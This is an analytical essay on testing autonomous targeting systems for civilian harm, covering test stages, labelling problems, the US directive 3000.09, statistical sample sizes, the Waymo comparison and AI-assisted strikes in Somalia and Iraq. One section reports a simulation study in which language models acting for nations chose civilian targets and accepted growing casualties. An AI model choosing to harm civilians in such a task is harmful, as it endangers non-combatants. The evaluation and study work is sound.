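Before a force lets an autonomous targeting system attack anyone, it needs some evidence of whether the system would do better than the force's own units. Testers can begin with stored images, move on to simulations, range trials and exercises with troops, and finish with a shadow trial, in which the system assesses real situations but nobody acts on its output. The conditions become more realistic, but the right answers become harder to establish, because testers know who is playing a civilian on a range but may never find out who was a civilian in a war.

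### From stored images to exercises

The cheapest test uses labelled images. For instance, annotators mark each person in frames of drone video as a fighter or a civilian. Developers train the software on most of the frames, then count how often its answers match the labels on the rest. This gives them the software's sensitivity and specificity for pictures of that kind. They don't learn whether the camera would have pointed the right way, whether the weapon would have hit its target, or who was hidden from the camera.

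The score may be too high even as a measure of recognition. A drone that films a courtyard for one minute at 30 frames per second produces 1,800 almost identical pictures. If developers divide these at random between training and testing, they will test the software on near copies of its training pictures. Reserving whole flights, or all the footage from certain towns, for testing makes the test harder and more like real use.

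In a simulation, developers can create situations that cameras seldom record. They can run a thousand versions of a car approaching a checkpoint, in fog or at night, carrying a family or a bomb, and they know the right answer each time because they wrote the scenario. If the system fires on the simulated family, they have found a fault. Finding no faults is weaker evidence, because simulated civilians do only what programmers thought of. In Iraq, for example, some drivers took a green warning laser for a signal to go, which a programmer might easily have left out.

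Range trials use real sensors in real weather. Actors play fighters, farmers and soldiers who surrender, and testers set out decoys such as dummy tanks. The system can select targets among the actors with its weapon disabled, then attack dummies with live ammunition. Testers learn whether the system's recognition still works in dust and glare, and whether the weapon goes where the system aims it. But the actors follow a script and know they are safe, whereas frightened people who hear a drone may run, crawl under a truck or gather up their children. From above, some of this may look like what fighters do.

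Operational trials add the troops who would use the system. Ordinary soldiers, not the manufacturer's engineers, choose where and when to release it and cope when the radio link fails, while another unit plays the enemy. Testers can also get around the problem of the counterfactual by staging the same situation twice, once for the system and once for a human-directed unit, and comparing the simulated casualties. They should use different troops each time, because troops who had already faced an ambush, for example, would expect it the second time.

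This exercise is the best way for a force to test the strike claim directly without hurting anyone. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the situations, which may differ from those in the war. A difference measured with ten civilians in an open market may not hold where families are hidden in basements. The exercise must also include enough situations to distinguish a real difference from luck.

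### Who decides what the right answer is?

Anyone who knows tanks can recognize one by sight, but whether a man is a civilian depends on the law and on his conduct: whether he belongs to an armed force, is taking part in the fighting or has surrendered. A man photographed with a rifle could be a fighter, a police officer or a shepherd guarding his flock. An annotator who has only the photograph must guess, and the developer then treats the guess as ground truth.

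Wrong labels can make the worse of two systems look better. Suppose annotators label 1,000 images and mistake 50 farmers with long tools for fighters. A system that identifies everyone correctly would disagree with 50 of the labels and score 95%. A system that has learned the annotators' mistake would identify the same 50 farmers as fighters and score 100%, so a buyer who trusted the scores would choose it even though it would attack farmers.

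Adding annotators helps only if they make different mistakes. Five annotators from the task force that bombed the cotton gin near Raqqa might well have all made the same mistake.

Labels are better when they draw on information outside the picture, such as an actor's script or an investigation that later established who someone was, though investigators don't reach every place. Labels are far more reliable in a war between uniformed armies, so a high score for recognising armoured vehicles deserves more trust than the same score for recognising insurgents.

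Some protected people and objects are easier to label because they carry a sign, such as the red cross, red crescent or red crystal that treaties give medical units. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, which Just Security published in April 2026, argues that tests leave out the recognition of protected emblems. If so, the omission is hard to excuse, because annotators can label a red cross without guessing anybody's intentions. Testers could put emblems on vehicles and roofs and film them from different heights, through smoke, and with thermal cameras, which may not pick up a painted cross. They should record how often the system detects an emblem and, separately, how often it then holds fire.

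A system that did well on this test would mainly protect hospitals, ambulances and their staff, since most civilians wear no emblem. Fighters sometimes misuse ambulances, and a medical unit that commits acts harmful to the enemy can lose its protection, normally only after a warning. These cases would remain difficult, because a system that tried to detect such misuse would again be judging behaviour, with the same uncertain labels.

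### Shadow trials and the cases nobody scores

In a shadow trial, the system receives the same video as a human crew during real operations and records what it would have done, without showing the crew. The civilians in the video aren't actors following a script, so they behave as they really do, and the system can't hurt them.

The answers are hard to score. In this invented trial, crews watched one suspect in each of 1,000 situations. They attacked 200 of the suspects, and investigators later established who those people were. Nobody checked who the other 800 were.

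| | System would attack | System would hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| Crew attacked a fighter | 142 | 38 |
| Crew attacked a civilian | 8 | 12 |
| Crew held fire, status unknown | 40 | 760 |

A developer who scores only the strikes gets a flattering result. The crews were right about 180 of their 200 targets, or 90%. Among those same people, the system would have attacked 150 and been right about 142, or 95%. It would have spared 12 of the 20 civilians whom the crews attacked. But it would also have attacked 40 people whom the crews left alone. If *x* of them were civilians, then

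civilians the system would have attacked = 8 + *x*, with *x* between 0 and 40.

The system's total could be anywhere from 8 to 48, compared with 20 for the crews. The system does better only if fewer than 12 of the 40 were civilians, and the trial doesn't show how many were. It also doesn't show how many fighters were among the 760 people whom both the crews and the system would have spared.

Following people up would solve this, but a longer trial would not, because the unknown cases would grow along with the known ones. Analysts could keep watching the 40, compare them with later intelligence, or ask neighbours where troops control the area. If they settled 30 of the cases and found five civilians, the range would shrink to between 13 and 23, which would still not settle the comparison. They could check a random sample of the 760 in the same way. As with strike investigations, the checkers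 should not know which people the system picked.

A shadow trial can also underrate the system. The system has only the footage the crew chose to film, whereas a drone flying on its own might have moved closer or waited longer, an advantage Arkin claims for robots. The trial also can't measure collateral damage, because the system never fires. Testers would have to estimate separately whether, for example, a smaller warhead might have spared the people next door.

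### When the conditions change

Project Maven illustrates distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which a force uses it. Early in its combat trials, the software was about 80% accurate, but the accuracy of early models reportedly fell below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%. Snow halved Maven's score in the later figures for tanks. These results are all old, and current models may do much better.

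Such failures can still happen because recognition software learns whatever features accompany a label in its training pictures. If most of the tanks are dark shapes on pale sand, the software may rely partly on the contrast, and it will then do badly with a white tank on snow. Developers can add snowy pictures, but the same problem may recur with forests, a new camera or a different coat of paint.

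A single average score can hide the problem. Take software that is right 80% of the time in desert and 30% in snow, and test it on pictures of which 90% show desert:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.

In a winter campaign with the proportions reversed, the same software is right 35% of the time. If testers reported a separate score for each condition, a commander could see which scores apply, but only for conditions the testers had thought of.

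Enemies also change their behavior, and they look for ways to make the system fail. In the earlier example of a town of 10,000 people, the strict setting flagged 60 of the 100 fighters and about 10 civilians. Suppose the fighters learn that the system detects rifles and start carrying them in sacks. It now flags only 20 fighters but still flags about 10 civilians. Its error rate for civilians hasn't changed, but a third of the people it flags are civilians, up from one in seven. If the commander then loosens the setting to catch more fighters, civilians carrying sacks of grain will be in danger.

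Testers can hire a red team to invent such tricks, but the team may have only a week on a range, while an enemy can keep inventing them throughout the war. Developers can also retrain the software on new footage, but the old version's test scores may not apply to the retrained one. If the enemy changes tactics every month and a full set of trials takes three months, a force that keeps updating its software to match will always be using a version that hasn't been fully tested.

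### Simulated decisions by language models

Armed forces are also exploring large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as planning aids. Such a model may never process images of targets, so it needs a different kind of test, one that examines which attacks it proposes.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) built a simulated crisis in which three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, acted for nations. The models chose from a catalogue of actions over several turns, and Drinkall ran 90 simulations set in three regions. Two measures tracked how often the models picked civilian targets and how often they picked dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces. A third, the simulated non-combatant casualty value, measured how much civilian harm a model would accept in a strike.

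All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with an average casualty value of 28.4. Gemini 2.5 chose an average of 0.90, with an average casualty value of 17.6. Across the study, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that asked each model a single question would have missed that rise, though the rise may reflect a worsening crisis as much as any change in the model's tolerance for casualties.

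The most useful result is the difference between models. In the same kind of crisis and under the same rules, one model chose civilian targets almost four times as often as another, so an army's choice of model affects the level of risk. How that risk compares with human planning is unknown, because the benchmark doesn't compare models with officers. The casualty values are also part of the simulation, so they measure the casualties a model would accept rather than those a real strike would cause.

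Drinkall does not claim that the scenarios have objectively correct answers, or that the results predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The three models also have newer successors, but the same method can be used to test those. It could also supply the missing baseline if researchers gave the same crises to serving officers, half with a model's advice and half without.

### What the Pentagon requires

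The main US rules on testing are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense issued the present text in January 2023, and it was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update. It requires the following:

- Engineers check the hardware and software, including how well they withstand cyberattacks.
- Testers run realistic developmental and operational trials against "adaptive adversaries" and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
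- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. Otherwise it must break off or ask an operator.
- Testers confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.
- After the first operational trials, the department keeps collecting data and tests further changes. It also monitors whether new surroundings call for more tests.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, though not from testing. They include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The testing rules would still apply, but no senior official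 would have to verify the results before troops got the weapon.

As written, the directive addresses distribution shift well. It requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so officials must decide whether a retrained model needs a new review. Software that only recommends targets may be exempt, because the directive applies only to weapon systems.

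The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements" "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require anyone to show that a weapon would reduce civilian harm, or to compare it with human-directed strikes. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but gives no number for an acceptable level.

Its definition of an unintended engagement also leaves out much of the harm. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It does not cover bystanders whose deaths the commander had accepted. If a system makes 1,000 attacks, hits the wrong people in 10 and kills bystanders within the permitted limits in another 100, its rate of unintended engagements is 1%, but its harmful-strike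 rate is 11%.

The directive makes sense as a safety policy. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, in which a person can step in, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the system's performance. When nobody can step in after launch, that trust rests mainly on tests. Tests can justify confidence that a weapon will do what its commander wants without showing that civilians will be safer.

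The directive also requires lawyers to carry out a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding. They must consider all applicable law, especially the law of war. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol similarly requires states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can therefore reject a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific target, or approve another only for places without civilians. They can also insist on test results for the conditions in which troops plan to use the weapon. But a finding that a weapon is lawful is not evidence for or against the strike claim.

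Outsiders can check little of this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that after the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision had clarified the process without imposing major new limits.

The update that Trump ordered could change the tests. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), his memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for assurance that fielded systems are robust and controllable. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing. A shorter schedule would probably reduce exercises and shadow trials first, because they take the longest, and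 leave image scores as the main evidence.

Some senators want to put the requirements into law. A bill by Senators Coons and Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would set rules for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has also approved text that would write the current review into law and set testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to apply those criteria, but the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

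The committee's text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a system selects a family's car and an operator stops the attack, nobody is hurt, so the error never appears in a casualty count. A repository could record such cases if operators report them and somebody finds out who was in the car.

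## How many trials would it take to show an improvement?

An autonomous targeting system that harmed civilians in one situation out of 20 would still have an 8% chance of getting through 50 realistic exercises without harming a simulated civilian. A good result is stronger evidence when there are more trials, but the number needed is often larger than a test range or a small war can supply.

### When nothing goes wrong

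Let *p* be the chance that the system harms a civilian in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. This gives a simple rule:

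upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Fifty clean trials therefore leave open a rate of up to about 6%, and it takes about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for military autonomy, used 215 different simulated configurations. A perfect score on all of them would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1.4%. (The agent it tested was far from perfect. It usually completed its mission but did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders.)

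A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. One that harms civilians in 0.5% of trials, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Evaluators can allow for failures by planning a longer test. To show a rate below 1%, they need about 474 trials if there is one failure and 630 if there are two. They should choose the length in advance, because a developer who can extend the test after each failure gets extra chances to pass.

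A US law sets a limit of this kind on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs. It bars their transfer abroad if more than 1% of the small bombs fail to explode, across all the environments where troops would use them. *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations* (Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues, 2014) discusses how to test for this. Testers can find duds by searching the range, but harm to civilians in a war is much easier to miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. For example, the Department of War acknowledges no civilian casualties from its 2025 operations in Iraq and Syria, but Airwars says the department failed to recognise harm from strikes in Syria.

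### Comparing two rates

A rate below 1% is an improvement only if the baseline is higher. To test the strike claim, evaluators have to compare two harmful-strike rates, *p*₁ without the system and *p*₂ with it. They must also decide how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, a study has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (its power). Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

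*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power. For a fall from 10% to 5%, *p̄* is 7.5%, and

*n* = [1.96 × √0.13875 + 0.842 × √0.1375]² / 0.05² ≈ 435.

In *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007) use the same two rates in an example about repeat operations on broken ankles. They get 433 because they round the constants. The table gives results for other reductions in the rate.

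| Fall in the harmful-strike rate | Strikes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 435 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% to 0.8% | 35,000 |

Small improvements take many strikes to detect because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between the rates. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of strikes. Detecting the fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 strikes in each group. That fall is a reduction of a fifth, the same proportion as the first-year fall in civilian harm in Afghanistan.

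Rare harm requires more trials for a different reason. In both rows where the rate halves, the expected total is between 65 and 70 harmful strikes. Most of the evidence comes from those strikes, and at a rate of 1% a force has to carry out many more attacks to record enough of them.

A small study can easily miss a large benefit. With 100 strikes in each group, the chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of strikes that harm civilians is 27%. A study that finds no significant reduction, as in the early AI experiments in Somalia, may therefore just have included too few strikes.

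If evaluators knew the human rate exactly, they would need only about 240 strikes by the system and no comparison group. The record of human-directed strikes is far too poor to establish that rate. Reports of failures alone can't fill the gap either. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which covers fields such as finance and health care, calls for more than 500 incidents to detect a threefold difference in harm between high and low automation. It also calls for a count of the deployments from which those incidents were drawn.

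### What raises the numbers

The formula assumes that each strike is independent of the others. In practice, strikes in one operation often share a commander, an informant and a town. If the informant is lying, ten strikes may go wrong together, and they provide little more evidence than one. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by

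design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of strikes per operation and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strikes in different operations) to 1 (identical). With ten strikes per operation and *ρ* at 0.1, the effect is 1.9, so 435 strikes become about 830. With 50 strikes per operation they become about 2,570. At *ρ* = 1, the number that matters is the number of operations, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out for patients who attend the same clinic.

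Most published values of *ρ* lie between 0 and 0.2, but they come from fields like education and medicine. Strikes by one machine could well be more alike. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. If the software mistakes a hot stove for an engine, every drone that runs it may make that mistake when people are cooking. Soldiers share bad habits too, but they don't all perceive a scene in the same way. The same problem affects simulations, where 300 runs of a single checkpoint scene provide evidence only about that scene.

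A force also needs to know where the system works. With four kinds of terrain and three kinds of target, detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in each of the 12 combinations takes 12 × 435 = 5,220 strikes per group. If testers spread 300 trials without civilian harm evenly across the combinations, each gets 25, and the true rate in any of them could still be as high as about 12%. Splitting the data also makes false alarms more likely. If the system made no difference anywhere, 12 separate tests would still have a 46% chance of showing at least one significant result.

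Undercounting makes a real difference harder to detect, even if investigators miss the same share of harm in both groups. If they find 60% of harmful strikes, true rates of 10% and 5% appear as 6% and 3%, and the study needs about 750 strikes in each group instead of 435. The effect could be much larger in Yemen, where the 2025 campaign involved more than 1,000 strikes, according to Airwars. The US accepts three harmful incidents, a rate of about 0.3%, while Airwars counts 30 or more, a rate of about 3%. Detecting a halving of the rate would take about 15,700 strikes in each group with the US count and 1,500 with Airwars's. These figures are rough because one incident can involve several strikes.

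Software updates make it harder to collect enough strikes with the same system. A Department of Defense testing guidebook (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons evaluators struggle to generalise from particular tests of AI. A force that carries out 100 strikes a month and updates the software monthly will never have 435 strikes with any one version. It can combine results across versions, but the average may hide a bad update. Suppose four versions harm civilians in 5% of strikes and a fifth does so in 15%, with 100 strikes each. The combined rate is 7%, which looks better than a baseline of 10%, even though the fifth version, now in use, is worse than the baseline.

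### Why deaths are harder to compare than harmful strikes

The US accepts 153 civilian deaths for 2025, of which 148 came from two strikes, on the port of Ras Isa and the detention centre in Saada. Without those strikes, the total would have been five. For 2024 the US had accepted two deaths, according to the Department of Defense. According to reports that Senator Reed's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* calls credible, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed at least 175 people, most of them children, which is more than the accepted total for all of 2025.

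A single strike that kills many civilians can reverse a comparison. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strikes without the system harm civilians, compared with 50 of 1,000 with it, and that each harmful strike kills three civilians. The death toll is then 300 without the system and 150 with it. But if one of the system's 50 harmful strikes hits a crowded building and kills 175, its toll rises to 322.

| | Human-directed strikes | With the system | With the system, including one disaster |
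|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful strikes | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Civilian deaths | 300 | 150 | 49 × 3 + 175 = 322 |
| Harmful-strike rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Deaths per strike | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The harmful-strike rate still shows an improvement, but deaths per strike have more than doubled and now exceed the figure for human-directed strikes. If the disaster had happened in the human-directed group, the system would have looked better than it was.

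The sample size for comparing averages depends on how widely the outcomes vary. Hickey and colleagues give the formula as

*n* = 2*σ*² × (1.96 + 0.842)² / (difference in averages)²,

where *σ*² is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If every harmful strike kills three people, *σ*² is about 0.6 and a study needs roughly 430 strikes in each group to detect the fall in deaths per strike from 0.30 to 0.15. If one strike in 1,000 of either kind kills 175, *σ*² rises to about 31, and the study needs about 22,000.

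Evaluators still need to count deaths, because a system can reduce the number of harmful strikes and kill more people overall. Suppose it halves ordinary harmful strikes, saving 0.15 lives per strike, but raises the chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. If the extra disasters add an average of 0.175 deaths per strike, total deaths rise. Detecting the change in the disaster rate would take about 23,500 strikes in each group. No force is likely to have data on that many strikes for a new system, so investigators would have to examine whether the system made each disaster more likely.

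### What happened with self-driving cars

This problem once looked hopeless for self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* how far the cars would have to drive to show they were safe. The American death rate on the roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

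Kalra and Paddock estimated that a test fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show with 95% confidence and 80% power that its death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers. Showing a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles, because injuries are more common than deaths. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

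Commercial service has since supplied much of the mileage. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58). Large differences take fewer miles to detect. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study in which Waymo's cars already had an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Deaths are so rare that Waymo still has too few miles for a significant result, so it does not report them separately.

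An independent study supports the company's main finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 50 million driverless miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. A fair comparison required filtering the crash data, because companies had to report even scraped undercarriages, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged that only 22% would normally have been reported to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records would have made the cars look more than four times as crash-prone as they were.

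Results also varied by city. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin over 21 million miles, though that figure doesn't cover all crashes. In Atlanta, the difference in injury crashes was statistically significant after 5.4 million miles in that city alone, according to Waymo (2026). None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so these miles can't show how the cars would handle it.

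Showing an improvement could take fewer trials for a targeting system than for a driverless car, because the harm is more frequent. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have fewer than four injury crashes per million miles, while strikes may harm civilians several times in every hundred. A few thousand strikes could therefore be enough, where cars needed millions of miles. But cars are easier to evaluate in other ways. Evaluators know how far Waymo has driven and have police records for human drivers, and other road users don't change tactics to defeat the software. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so the IIHS researchers could count 50 police-reportable crashes for Waymo's rival Cruise but could not calculate a rate. Outsiders can't calculate a rate of civilian harm either if armed forces don't publish how many strikes used a system.

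Waymo also pools the miles driven by many software versions, because analyzing each version separately would weaken the statistics. It uses separate tests to decide whether each new version is ready. This approach is reasonable when the new version resembles the old ones, but risky after a major change.

### Getting by with fewer trials

If a study can't reach the required size, Hickey and colleagues suggest counting a broader outcome to get more events. Evaluators of a targeting system could count near misses, such as attacks in which a civilian was inside the danger zone at launch. If these happened in 30% of strikes without the system and 15% with it, about 120 strikes in each group would be enough to show the improvement. Measuring how far the nearest civilian was from the explosion would provide more information than recording only whether a near miss happened. Bhandari and colleagues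 report that 37% of small surgical trials with continuous measures had adequate power, compared with 18.6% of those with yes-or-no outcomes.

Counting near misses can safely reduce the number of trials only if near misses predict harm equally well for people and machines. A drone that breaks off many attacks may record more near misses than a crew that never noticed the civilians. To check the link, the evaluators would need some data on actual harm, and so some of the trials they had hoped to avoid.

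Testers can also concentrate on difficult scenes and then correct for having done so, a method called importance sampling. In DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the correction weights each result by how likely the scene is in normal operation. Say a system fails in 50 of 500 hard scenes and none of 500 easy ones. The raw failure rate is 5%, but if only 2% of real situations are hard, the estimate is

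0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.2%.

This estimate assumes that 2% of situations are hard. If 10% are hard in the next war, the overall failure rate rises to 1%. An enemy who learns which scenes confuse the system will try to create more of them. Easy scenes could also add failures, because zero failures in 500 easy trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, which would raise the total from 0.2% to about 0.8%. Testing hard cases finds faults efficiently, but it can't replace testing a large sample of ordinary cases unless testers have good reason to think that failures are confined to the hard ones.

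Prior information can reduce the number of new trials. Suppose an earlier version of the software passed 300 trials without harming anyone, and evaluators agree to count each as half a trial of the new version. That gives them the equivalent of 150 trials, so they need another 150 without harm to reach the 300 required for a bound of 1%. The weight of one half is a judgement. It may be too low after a minor correction to the software, and is probably far too high after a move from desert to city. Evaluators should agree on the weight before they see the new results, preferably with someone who doubts the system. Otherwise, the developer can choose whatever weight produces a pass.

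The last option is to begin using the system on a small scale and check the results as they arrive. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for cars, with rules that regulators would revise as they learned more. Repeated checks require a stricter significance level. If there is no real difference, analysts who check five times and stop as soon as a result reaches the usual 5% level have about a 14% chance of announcing one. Using a level of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%.

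Monitoring also needs a rule for when to suspend the system. Suppose 10% of strikes harm civilians at baseline, and a force agrees to suspend the system if at least ten of its first 50 strikes do. If the system is no worse than the baseline, there is about a 2.5% chance that it will be suspended. If it harms civilians at twice the baseline rate, the chance is 56%. A stricter limit would suspend more harmful systems, but also more acceptable ones.

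The rule also can't work faster than the investigations it relies on, and the Department of War still had Yemen cases open about nine months after that campaign ended. A force could finish all 50 strikes long before it learned of the tenth harmful one. Even with immediate and perfect reporting, the rule would stop the system only after at least ten strikes had harmed civilians, which is a strong reason to get as much evidence as possible from exercises and shadow trials first.

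## What does the record of AI-assisted strikes show so far?

Armed forces have used AI to find targets in wars since at least 2017, but none appears to have published a comparison of civilian harm with and without it. Outsiders have had to work from casualty records. Their most direct attempt is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept that compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Project Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017. Maven is a decision-support system, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

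### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi, citing Katrina Manson's book about the programme, reports that Maven was sent to Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Developers had first trained its software on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so it should have suited the terrain there better than in most places. The table takes the investigation's figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last three rows are calculated from them.

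| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Harmful-strike rate | about 1 in 7 | over 1 in 5 | 1.4 |
| Harmful strikes | about 9 | about 31 | 3.4 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Deaths per harmful strike | about 2.8 | about 2.5 | 0.9 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

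The rise in the harmful-strike rate could easily be due to chance. Over both periods together, 40 of 217 strikes harmed civilians, or 18.4%. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

*z* = (31/153 − 9/64) / √[0.184 × 0.816 × (1/64 + 1/153)] ≈ 1.1.

If the true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would turn up about 28% of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. A study would need about 580 strikes in each period to reliably detect a rise from 14% to 20%, and more if strikes in the same operation tend to go wrong together.

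A change of policy can explain the jump from 64 strikes to 153, which is too large to be due to chance. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians, even without Maven at Baledogle.

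The rules changed before the software arrived, so an analyst could partly avoid this problem by comparing only the pre-Maven months under the looser rules with the period after Maven. This would hold the rules roughly constant, but the first group would have fewer than 64 strikes, so the result would be even less precise.

Secrecy may also have inflated the earlier rate. The United States had run its campaign in Somalia covertly for over a decade. If strikes that hurt nobody were less likely to reach the press in those years, Airwars would have missed some of them, and the true rate before Maven would be lower than one in seven.

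A bigger gap is that nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. Suppose a quarter of them did, and that Maven doubled the harmful-strike rate from 14% to 28%. The overall rate would rise only to

0.75 × 14% + 0.25 × 28% = 17.5%,

which 153 strikes could not distinguish from no change. A large benefit would be just as hard to see. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

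Critics can fairly say that civilian deaths in Somalia rose after the US military introduced AI there, but this doesn't show that AI caused the rise, and the investigators say that other factors contributed. Supporters could argue that Maven prevented an even larger increase under the looser rules, which the figures neither rule out nor support. Palantir's spokesperson told the investigators that Maven's technology is "critical" to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the reported reply contains no figures. The official record would not help either side, since US forces acknowledge only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007.

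A repeat of the study with newer software would have worse data, because in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm. The command still acknowledges strikes, and had acknowledged 106 in Somalia in 2026 by early December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). That is already more than the yearly average for the two years after Maven arrived.

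### A death in al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan killed three people. One missile hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing next to it. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets.

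The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian that night and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, suggests that this was the first time any military had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. (Israel has used AI to find targets in Gaza but has never officially accepted killing civilians in those strikes.)

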